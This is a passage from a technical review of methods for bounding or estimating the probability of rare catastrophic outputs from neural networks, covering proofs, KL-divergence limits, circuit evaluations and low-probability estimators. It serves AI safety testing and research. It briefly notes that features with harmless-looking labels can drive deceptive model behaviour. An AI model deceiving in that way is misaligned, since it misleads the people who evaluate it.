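In the proofs about the largest of several numbers, the researchers either certify a case, so that $u_i = 0$, or write it off, so that $u_i = 1$. The limit on $p$ is then the total probability of the cases they write off, which must be no more than 10⁻⁹. For the networks that read four numbers, each input has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so writing off even one would make the limit about 60 times too high. These networks are wrong on about 13,000 inputs on average, so no valid proof could give a limit as low as 10⁻⁹.

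A proof might still show that a network almost never makes a particular kind of mistake. The method works with any formally defined score, including $1 - C(M(x))$, which is 0 for a catastrophe and 1 otherwise. Suppose only answers that are too low by 32 or more count as catastrophic. A network that sometimes answers 39 when the right answer is 40 might never answer 8. The proof would only have to show that the worst-case error is too small to cause a mistake that large, which is easier than showing that the answer is right. For a language model, the detector $C$ might itself be a neural network, and the proof would have to cover that network too.

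Proof and sampling could also be combined. Suppose a proof certifies all but a fraction $w$ of the inputs, and a tester runs the network on $N$ random inputs from the remainder and sees no failures. By the rule of three, $p$ is below about $3w/N$ with 95% confidence. With 65,536 runs, $w$ would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to reach 10⁻⁹, so the proof would have to certify 99.998% of inputs, instead of the 99.9999999% needed without sampling. This is a much weaker requirement, but still far above the 95.3% that the cubic proof certifies.

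Unlike sampling, certifying a case guarantees that the network cannot fail on any input in it, however often users or attackers choose those inputs. Gross and colleagues point out that they can therefore recalculate the bound for any other distribution over the same inputs by changing the weights $q_i$. The bound may be much worse if the new distribution favours the cases they did not certify, and it would fall to zero if someone deliberately chose only those cases.

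### Proof or estimate

The Alignment Research Center prefers heuristic estimates largely because a proof has to rule out every coincidence. In the example with 10,000 contributions, a proof must show that the signs do not line up, even if there is no reason why they should. There may be no short proof of this, just as no one has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors don't accumulate. ARC's estimator can assume that the signs are independent and give a probability of 10⁻²³. It would also give different estimates for networks with different risks, whereas worst-case proofs might give the same useless bound for all of them.

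Proponents of proofs reply that such an estimate can be wrong without warning. Suppose that on one input in a million, something in the input makes all 10,000 contributions positive, so that the total is 100 and the network fails. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹⁷. Someone who attempted a proof would get a useless bound, but would at least know that they had not shown the network to be safe.

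ARC answers that the advice should mention whatever makes the signs line up. But the "train and explain" version of its principle guarantees accuracy only on average over training runs, so the error on a particular network could still be large. A developer who wants to be sure about the network they are about to release would need a stronger guarantee.

A proof can also give false reassurance if it is about the wrong input distribution or a faulty detector. Gross and colleagues' proofs treat numbers as exact, although computers round them. They expect that existing methods could close this gap, but they left that for later work. Because these assumptions are explicit, a critic can examine them one at a time, which is much harder to do with the presumption that thousands of unexplained quantities are independent.

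The two camps overlap. ARC funded the work on compact proofs, and Gross and colleagues suggest that relaxing the worst-case assumptions to heuristic ones might solve the problem of noise. Gross told Filan that he would prove what he could about the structured parts of a network and use heuristic arguments or sampling for the rest, though he stressed that this was his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. This seems the most promising use of proofs for rare events, because it limits the unproved assumptions to the part of the network that looks like noise. The estimate would still be badly wrong if a rare failure depended on unrecognised structure in that part.

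## Whether a small average error limits the probability of a rare event

A proof covers every input it is about, but most explanations come with only an average score. If an explanation reproduces a network's typical behaviour almost perfectly, it cannot be badly wrong very often, and simple inequalities limit how often. But that limit is something like once in 200 inputs, which is far too weak when the question is about events that happen once in a billion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general point that when losses have a long tail, their mean does not summarise what we care about.

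Apart from figures credited to a paper, the numbers below are worked examples, not published results.

### Errors that cancel

Loss recovered depends on the difference between two average losses, so increases in loss on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. Suppose that replacing part of a network with its explanation raises the loss by 10 nats on 1% of inputs and lowers it by 0.1 nats on the other 99%. The average rises by only 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001 nats, so the explanation looks almost perfect. But on the 1%, the replacement makes the correct token about 22,000 times less likely than the network does ($e^{10}$ ≈ 22,000). A slightly larger decrease on the 99% would make the average change exactly zero. A signed average therefore doesn't limit how often the explanation is wrong.

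The loss also depends only on the token that came next. If a dangerous word never appears in the test text, the loss does not directly penalise an explanation for misjudging that word's probability.

Testers can avoid both problems by measuring the loss on text that the network itself has written. If $P$ is the network's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the explanation's, the average rise in loss is then

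$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right],$$

which is the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

### How often an error can be large

Another way to stop errors cancelling is to average their absolute size. Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the network's loss and the explanation's on the input $x$, and let $\delta$ be the average of $|g(x)|$. If a share $s$ of the inputs have gaps of at least $t$, those inputs alone contribute at least $st$ to the average. So $st$ cannot exceed $\delta$, and

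$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[|g(x)| \ge t\big] \le \frac{\delta}{t}.$$

By Markov's inequality, an average gap of 0.1 nats allows up to 1% of inputs to have a gap of 10 nats or more. To guarantee a share of at most 10⁻⁹, the average gap would have to be at most 10⁻⁸ nats. No inequality using only the average can give a tighter bound, because an explanation that is perfect on 99% of inputs and wrong by 10 nats on the rest has an average gap of exactly 0.1 nats.

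Even an average error as low as 10⁻⁸ would be of little use to a tester who had to measure it by sampling. A gap of 10 nats on one input in a billion adds 10⁻⁸ to the true average but almost always adds nothing to the measured one. Ruling out such a gap would take three billion runs, the same number as looking for the catastrophes directly, which requires no explanation.

### From an average divergence to a probability of harm

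The gap in loss does not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, so we can compare how often the network and the explanation produce a catastrophe. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophic output from the network, as before, and let $q$ be the probability when the explanation replaces the network. The hope is that the explanation is simple enough that we can calculate $q$, and that a small average error will keep $p$ close to $q$.

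Let $\delta$ now be the KL divergence from the network's output distribution to the explanation's, averaged over inputs from $D$. Merging outcomes into broader categories can never increase a KL divergence. This is the data processing inequality. If we merge all outputs into two categories, catastrophic and not, we get

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side is usually written $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)$. Suppose the explanation implies a catastrophe probability of 10⁻¹², and its average divergence from the network is 0.1 nats. Solving for $p$ shows that the network's true rate of catastrophes could be as high as 0.47%, nearly five billion times the explanation's figure. The inequality guarantees that $p$ is at most 10⁻⁹ only if $\delta$ is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ or less.

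The limit is this loose because KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the explanation's probability for a catastrophe shrinks. If the explanation gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹² when the true figure is 0.47%, each catastrophe contributes about 22 nats, which adds only 0.1 nats to the average. The limit is also exact, because a network that had a 0.47% chance of catastrophe on every input, and otherwise behaved just as the explanation predicts, would have an average divergence of 0.1 nats. Lowering the explanation's probability to 10⁻²⁰ reduces the limit on $p$ only to 0.26%.

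The limit is weaker still if the divergence is measured from the explanation to the network instead of from the network to the explanation. The average is then over the explanation's outputs, which almost never include a catastrophe, and a divergence of 0.1 nats allows $p$ to reach 9.5%. Longer responses also weaken the limit, because the divergences of successive tokens add up. If the average is 0.1 nats per token over responses of 100 tokens, the total is 10 nats and $p$ could be as high as 39%.

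### How far real explanations are from this standard

In most published work the average divergence is far larger than 10⁻⁹, and a few researchers have also measured the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits. One completes the sentence about Mary and John with the right name, another completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the third predicts which argument of a Python function comes next in the function's description. The researchers replaced all activations outside each circuit with those from a second, altered input, and calculated the KL divergence from the network's output to the circuit's.

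They did this for a million random pairs of inputs. In one version of the test, the altered input matched the original input in the same ways as in the circuits' original evaluations, for instance by mentioning the same place and object. The table gives their results for that version, in nats. The last column applies the inequality above, assuming that the circuit gives some unwanted output a probability of 10⁻¹².

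| Circuit | Average | 99.99th percentile | Largest | Limit on $p$ from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.38% |
| Right name | 0.59 | 5.34 | 8.83 | 2.6% |
| Function argument | 1.38 | 7.33 | 9.97 | 5.8% |

Even the best of these averages is more than ten million times too large to keep $p$ below 10⁻⁹.

The worst case for the circuit that chooses names was 15 standard deviations above its average. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any altered sentence to be paired with any original, the circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15 nats and the largest to 14.64. The sentences that caused this were ordinary. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the network's top choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components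 outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active when the gift is romantic. Their test sentences used only eight objects, and they wonder what would happen with others, such as an atomic bomb.

A tester learns much more from the largest error than from the average. By the rule of three, if a million independent pairs produce no divergence above 0.60 nats for the circuit that completes years, then with 95% confidence fewer than three pairs in a million exceed it. Markov's inequality, applied to the average of 0.08, gives only a limit of about 13%. The better limit depends on the number of pairs tested, $N$, so like any other limit from sampling it can't go below about $3/N$. For percentiles, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a similar rule, and calculate that an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a small safety margin, takes about 31,000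 samples.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce a network's mistakes. GPT-2 Small, the network in the study of Mary and John, picks the wrong name in a little under 1% of such sentences. A circuit that matched all the network's right answers and none of its wrong ones would therefore agree with it about 99% of the time. Four circuits came close to this. When average activations replaced the missing components, the circuits agreed with the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. One of the four, the original circuit that researchers had assembled by hand, had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

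Some of this gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several tasks, though it remained for every circuit that chooses names. The gap was reversed for one circuit on the Python task, which reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers.

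The researchers also repaired the hand-built circuit by restoring the outputs of some attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. These 63 additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The circuit had therefore been missing a mechanism that its average score did not reveal. However, the researchers chose the additions by checking which ones reproduced known errors, and this cannot be done for a failure that has never occurred.

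Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are less worried by extreme scores on single inputs. They argue that these scores arise mostly because faithfulness is a ratio. Suppose the network's preference for a singular verb changes by 0.01 when the sentence changes, and the circuit's changes by 0.05. The circuit's response is five times the network's, which looks very bad, although the two differ by only 0.04. If the network's response were 0.80 and the circuit's 0.76, the same difference would give a ratio of 0.95, which looks excellent.

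This is a fair criticism of scores that are ratios, but it does not explain away the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. KL divergence has no such denominator, and a circuit that outputs "them" instead of "Tiffany" is wrong. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also report a result that is more worrying for rare inputs. When they rephrased the same task with different sentence templates, GPT-2 Small used different circuits, and the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no edges (connections between components). They doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers a task, because people can phrase it in endless ways. If they are right, even a good average score over ten templates describes only those ten.

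### The "lethality" feature

One could try to calculate the average error instead of estimating it from samples, so that rare inputs count even if they are never sampled. The Alignment Research Center has worked out a way to do this for something like a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its features from sampled activations. If catastrophic inputs are rare, its training data is unlikely to contain any, so it may never learn the features that distinguish them.

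ARC's alternative describes the activations at a layer as a random sum of features,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j v_j,$$

where each $v_j$ is a fixed list of numbers, one for each neuron, and each $a_j$ is a random strength. Every feature has its own distribution of strengths, and the strengths are independent of one another. Starting from such a description of one layer, an algorithm looks for the description of the next layer with the smallest KL divergence from what the network would produce. It estimates this divergence with a formula, not from samples, so an event with a probability of 10⁻¹² contributes to it in proportion.

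Because the strengths are independent, the algorithm can multiply probabilities. ARC imagines a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a different feature makes the action extreme in each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100, the algorithm estimates the probability of a flag as 10⁻⁴⁰.

ARC then points out a flaw in its own method. KL divergence is an average, so minimising it favours features that describe typical behaviour. A "lethality" feature might help greatly in predicting whether an action is catastrophic while being nearly useless for predicting ordinary activations. Suppose such a feature is active on one input in a billion, and that leaving it out increases the error by 20 nats on those inputs. The average increase is 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. A feature that reduces the error by a hundredth of a nat on 1% of inputs lowers the average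 by 10⁻⁴ nats, which is 5,000 times as much. If the number of features is limited, the algorithm would keep the second feature and drop the first, even though it had calculated both effects correctly.

The same problem can arise with the assumption of independence. In the example with 20 directions, suppose that on one input in a million something switches on all 20 features together, so that the true probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶. By the inequality for $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)$, ignoring this connection need not add more than about 0.00008 nats to the average error, so finding it would barely help an algorithm that only reduces its average error.

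ARC would like to replace KL divergence with an objective that is more sensitive to differences affecting the probability of catastrophe, but calls how to define one a major open question. This is hard because we would have to identify the inputs that matter in order to give them extra weight, and if we could already do that, we would need the explanation much less.

### Matching sampling is also an average

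ARC's matching sampling principle asks for an accurate estimate of $p$, which is closer to what we want than a faithful description of the network. But it measures accuracy by squared error, which is also an average, and always answering zero can satisfy it, as in the earlier example with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and 65,536 runs. In general, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/N$ for $N$ random runs and $p^2$ for the constant answer. Zero is therefore at least as good as sampling whenever

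$$p^2 \le \frac{p(1-p)}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \le \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The formal statement of the principle averages over contexts, which makes it somewhat stronger than this suggests. Suppose a failure is possible in only one context in a million, and has a probability of one in 1,000 there. The overall probability is again 10⁻⁹, and the squared error allowed for 65,536 runs is still about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. But always answering zero now gives an average squared error of 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻³)², or 10⁻¹², which is 65 times too large. To satisfy the principle, an estimator has to detect failures that a sampler would detect if given the right context. It can still ignore any failure whose probability stays below $1/N$ in every context.

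The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do better on trained networks by using their structure. *Competing with sampling* says that a mechanistic estimator has to find the reason for the average, while a sampler infers that there is one. In the example with three independent conditions, an estimator that gets the probability of each within 10% will be within about a third of the true $p$, however small $p$ is. This accuracy comes from the network having the structure the estimator assumes, not from the squared-error guarantee. An estimator could satisfy the formal conditions on every network and still be useless for probabilities below $1/N$, so its accuracy on rare events needs separate evidence.

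### When an average does help

An average can limit the tail if it is taken over the right inputs. Suppose researchers have good reason to believe that a failure can happen only on a particular set of inputs, such as requests about one class of chemicals, and that this set has probability 10⁻⁶ under $D$. To keep $p$ below 10⁻⁹ overall, they need a failure rate below one in 1,000 within the set. If the explanation's failure rate there is one in a million, its average divergence on the set must be at most about 0.006 nats. That limit is a million times looser than 6 × 10⁻⁹, and only about 13 times smaller than the best average in the table of circuits.

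However, a tester who can draw inputs from this set could also run the network on about 3,000 of them and, if none failed, get the same limit on the failure rate from the rule of three, without using the explanation's score. The explanation is useful at an earlier step, because it gives a reason to think that failures cannot happen outside this set.

Weighting errors more heavily has had modest results so far. When Zhang and colleagues gave the network's mistakes half of the total weight in their search for a circuit, the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A shortage of errors does not seem to be the whole problem. In one multiple-choice science task, 38.4% of the examples in the search were already errors, but a circuit with 1% of the network's connections matched 80.3% of the right answers and only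 54.4% of the wrong ones.

A proved limit on every input is much more powerful than an average of the same size. Suppose someone proves that, for every input and every output, the network's probability is at most $e^{t}$ times the explanation's. Adding up the catastrophic outputs gives

$$p \le e^{t} q.$$

With $t$ = 0.1 and $q$ = 10⁻¹², $p$ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹². An average divergence of 0.1 allowed 0.47%.

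Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove related limits for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network that receives a single image, then use a verification program to prove that the two sets of outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every image within a small distance of the given ones. Circuits chosen in the usual way, by checking sampled images, stayed within the tolerance throughout this region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits did so every time and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

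These circuits had passed their tests on the sampled images, so they failed on inputs very close to ones they had handled correctly. The guarantee still covers only the small region, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle the largest models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judges that the understanding needed to verify large, general AI systems is well beyond the field. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides a different guarantee, proving that a circuit will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. That guarantee does not cover how the network behaves on a new input.

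The remaining way to estimate the tail from an average is to assume a shape for the distribution of errors. If the divergences for the circuit that completes years followed a bell curve, with the average of 0.08 and standard deviation of 0.06 that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report, a value of 0.60 would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. They found one such value in a million pairs, so the bell curve is badly wrong even for the best of the three circuits. For the circuit that chooses names, the divergence that only one pair in $n$ exceeds grows by about 1.5 nats for each tenfold increase in $n$. Extending that trend would put the worst pair in a billion at around 14 nats, which is more believable. But that forecast would apply only to sentences built from the same templates and the same eight objects, so it would not cover the example of Mary's atomic bomb.

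Independence between mechanisms is a more promising assumption, because researchers can look for reasons to believe it in the network itself, though they can be mistaken about those reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an explanation of how small networks carry out group operations that other researchers later argued was incomplete, proposing a different one. The review also warns that features with harmless-looking descriptions can influence deceptive behaviour. An explanation can be accurate on average and still mislabel the feature on which the independence assumption depends.

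## Whether estimates made without finding a bad input are accurate

Researchers can calculate a probability for an output that no one has seen if they assume that parts of the network are independent. They can check the calculation only on events whose true probability they can establish another way. Wu and Hilton set up such a check for small language models, and later researchers have reused it. Wu and Hilton compared two methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output with two that estimate its probability without finding any such input.

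### Two ways to search and two ways to extrapolate

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They drew the inputs from eight distributions, including hexadecimal digits, random English words, jumbled Python code ending in a colon, and the words "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

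To choose a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and picks the highest. Both search methods look for inputs that raise the target's logit. Token-gradient importance sampling considers each position in the input separately. It estimates how much each possible token would raise the target's logit at that position, on average, and then draws inputs from

$$Q_i(t) \propto D_i(t)\,e^{s_i(t)/T}.$$

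Here $D_i(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ at position $i$, $s_i(t)$ is its estimated effect there, and $T$ controls how far the search departs from $D$.

This method overlooks combinations. Suppose the target wins only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. No single token in either position helps much on average, so the method has little reason to favour any of them. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling scores the whole input instead, using

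$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{z(x)/T},$$

where $z(x)$ is the target's logit on the input $x$. There is no direct way to draw from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. It changes one token at a time and prefers replacements that look likely to raise the logit. Both search methods then use importance weights to recover the probability under $D$.

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from what happens inside it. The simpler one records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input. It fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and uses the curve to estimate the probability of a shortfall of zero or less.

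The more ambitious method, quadratic logit decomposition, applies ARC's presumption of independence. It records the activations from which the model calculates its logits, and splits each list of activations into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated across the sample, and the method then treats them as independent. If they are, the component from one input could just as well have occurred with the remainder from another, so $n$ recorded lists give $n^2$ synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these on which the target has the highest logit. With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs that Wu and Hilton made to establish the true probabilities. The method still needs little compute, because it can count these cases without trying the combinations one at a time.

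Suppose the target output occurs only when both parts are extreme, and each part is independently extreme on one input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each part will be extreme six or seven times, but probably never on the same input. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives about 43 occurrences of the target output among 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the correct probability of 10⁻⁸. The method works badly if the target output depends on one part alone, because the sample is then unlikely to contain a value extreme enough. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for a direction that would make the two parts contribute roughly equally.

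### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Comparing the methods requires a score for estimates that range over many powers of ten. Squared error is unsuitable, because an estimate ten times too high counts 100 million times more for an event of probability 10⁻⁵ than for one of 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate, the loss is

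$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

It depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, is zero when they are equal, and penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

The Itakura–Saito loss also favours the right estimate when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an event is equally likely to have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. A score that counted errors in powers of ten would favour an estimate of 10⁻⁷, the midpoint on that scale. The Itakura–Saito loss favours the ordinary average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. This is the better estimate for a developer who wants to know how many failures to expect, because across many such cases the events would occur at that rate. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

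An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, however, and the search methods returned zero whenever they found no input that produced the target. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate with

$$a\,\hat p^{\,c} + b$$

before scoring it, and chose the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ to make the loss as small as possible. They fitted separate constants for each method and distribution.

With this adjustment, a method whose estimates were always 1,000 times too low would get a perfect score, because setting $a$ to 1,000 would correct them. The 2024 results therefore show how well each method distinguishes more likely events from rarer ones, but not whether its unadjusted estimates were accurate.

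### Search did better in 2024

Both search methods had lower losses than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell-curve method. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the bell-curve method as barely better than giving the same well-chosen answer for every token. That constant answer also represents naive sampling, which would return zero for almost every token, leaving the adjustment to determine the estimate. Every method therefore beat naive sampling, though the bell-curve method did so only narrowly.

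Token-gradient search did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens, which the token-gradient method cannot detect. More sophisticated search methods already existed, and ARC acknowledges that they might have done better. Wu and Hilton did not try them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

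ARC still saw a role for extrapolation when searching for a bad input is hopeless. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. No one knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular hash. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

In 2025, a reader asked about the Low Probability Estimation paper under a forum post by David Matolcsi, who had contributed to the theory behind the experiment. The reply called the paper "a negative result about our agenda" because the method inspired by ARC's ideas had done worse than the baseline. It added that the evidence was not conclusive, since these were only the first experiments.

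This is a fair reading of the result, but the experiment was a limited test of ARC's ideas. Quadratic logit decomposition takes only the independence assumption from ARC's theory. It measures the two parts by running the model on random inputs, whereas a fully mechanistic estimate would deduce their distribution from the weights. The code also had a bug.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins University found the bug while working on *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The code for quadratic logit decomposition wrongly rejected some valid solutions when choosing the direction for the split, and fixing this improved the method's results. Parulekar and Liu mainly criticised the scoring, because fitting $a$, $b$ and $c$ requires the true probabilities, and a developer who had those would not need an estimate.

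They propose a loss that can score the original estimates, including zeros. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty at every probability $t$ between the true probability and the estimate. The penalty grows with distance from the true probability, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it steeper near zero, so underestimates are penalised more. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the same relative error add about the same loss for common and rare events.

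If $\varepsilon$ is zero, setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly, and setting it to 1.5 treats an estimate ten times too high the same as one ten times too low. The formula then gives these losses:

| Estimate | Equal penalties ($\alpha$ = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha$ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
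| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

For an audit of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting $\alpha$ between 3 and 6, which penalises underestimates even more. They also suggest giving extra weight to the rarest events.

They then tried an estimator based on multilevel splitting, a method that physicists use to simulate rare events. It replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely steps. If $s$ is the margin by which the target's logit beats all the others, the event is $s \ge 0$. For a series of rising thresholds $L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0$ set so low that every input passes it,

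$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Parulekar and Liu start with 2,000 lists of activations from ordinary inputs. They set the first threshold so that 40% of the lists pass it, discard the rest, and copy those that passed until there are 2,000 again. They then move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. This gives them 2,000 varied lists from which to set the next threshold. They repeat the process until the target output scores highest, then multiply the fractions that passed in each round to estimate the probability. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

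The random steps change the activations directly rather than the text. Activations vary smoothly, so the method can approach the event gradually, which is much harder when it can only swap one word for another. But the method needs a probability distribution over activations to determine which changes are plausible. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and assume each follows a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. They also assume the rescaled activations are independent, so their method, too, depends on a presumption of independence.

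They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. The table gives the average losses, with $\varepsilon$ set to a tiny positive number.

| Penalties | Layers | Token-gradient search | Random-walk search | Quadratic logit decomposition | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
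| Underestimates cost more | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The search methods now come last because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and no adjustment corrects for this. How far behind they are depends on $\varepsilon$, which determines how heavily the loss penalises an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu found that increasing $\varepsilon$ sharply reduced the search methods' losses but hardly changed the order of the other two methods.

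Which of those two methods is better depends on how much worse we consider an underestimate than an overestimate. Multilevel splitting does at least as well when we penalise both equally, because its errors fall on both sides of the truth. Quadratic logit decomposition does better when we penalise underestimates more, because it usually guesses too high. For example, its loss of 5.3 under the unequal penalties for the one-layer model on Python code is the loss it would have if every estimate were about 550 times too high.

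Developers cannot rely on a method's tendency to overestimate, even if that may seem the safer error in a safety test. On hexadecimal digits, quadratic logit decomposition had an average loss of about 14,600 for the two-layer model, under the measure that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Overestimates cannot explain this, since even calling a one-in-a-billion event certain gives a loss of only about 20. At least one estimate must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

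### How wrong the estimates are

When Parulekar and Liu repeated multilevel splitting, its estimates for the same token typically varied by no more than about 25%, but its errors were much larger. Across settings, the standard deviation of the error from one token to another ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, so an error of one standard deviation is a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000. For quadratic logit decomposition, the range was 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten. Getting the same answer from repeated runs of either method is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

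The true values are uncertain, since Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs produced only a few hits for the rarest tokens. This adds an error of about 0.2 powers of ten, which is too little to explain the spread but does affect the comparison between methods. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, multilevel splitting no longer beat quadratic logit decomposition in every model under equal penalties. Its advantage was mainly on rare events, and quadratic logit decomposition did better in the two-layer and four-layer models for events more common than about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

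Parulekar and Liu traced many of the worst underestimates from multilevel splitting to the distribution they assumed for the activations. They tested distributions with different tails on 12 tokens for each of three types of input. On hexadecimal digits, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when they assumed a normal distribution. This fell to 8% with the distribution from their main experiment and to zero with one that had even heavier tails. Letting activations take extreme values together, rather than independently, also eliminated these failures. On the other two types of input, the choice of distribution made little difference.

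The estimate of a rare event's probability can depend mostly on an assumption about how often extreme activations occur, and ordinary inputs provide little evidence about that. Parulekar and Liu chose their distribution by testing it on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are high enough to measure by ordinary sampling. A developer could do the same with a large model, but would have to assume that a distribution that works at 10⁻⁵ still works at 10⁻⁹.

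An estimator that works on activations can also count cases that cannot occur, because some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation and recommend using their estimates as evidence alongside searches for real inputs.

Multilevel splitting is also slow. For the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for quadratic logit decomposition and 72 and 132 seconds for the two search methods. Some of the advantage of multilevel splitting over search may therefore come from using more computation.

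### Networks that no one has trained

After the 2024 experiment, Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to networks with random weights. These are much easier to analyse, and every trained network starts this way. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer, can outperform sampling on such networks.

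ARC gave these networks random inputs from a bell curve and estimated the average output. For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, one run takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer, because every neuron is connected to every neuron in the next layer. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, so for a fixed number of layers, the two costs grow as follows:

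$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

ARC proved that its best algorithm needs only this smaller amount of compute when the required accuracy is roughly that of $n^2$ samples or more. For any given number of layers, the algorithm therefore needs less compute than sampling to reach such accuracy once the network is wide enough. The proof does not give that width, and its accuracy guarantee is an average over random choices of the weights.

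ARC tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. Across compute budgets spanning seven powers of ten, its best algorithms matched the accuracy of sampling with less arithmetic, in some cases less than a hundredth as much.

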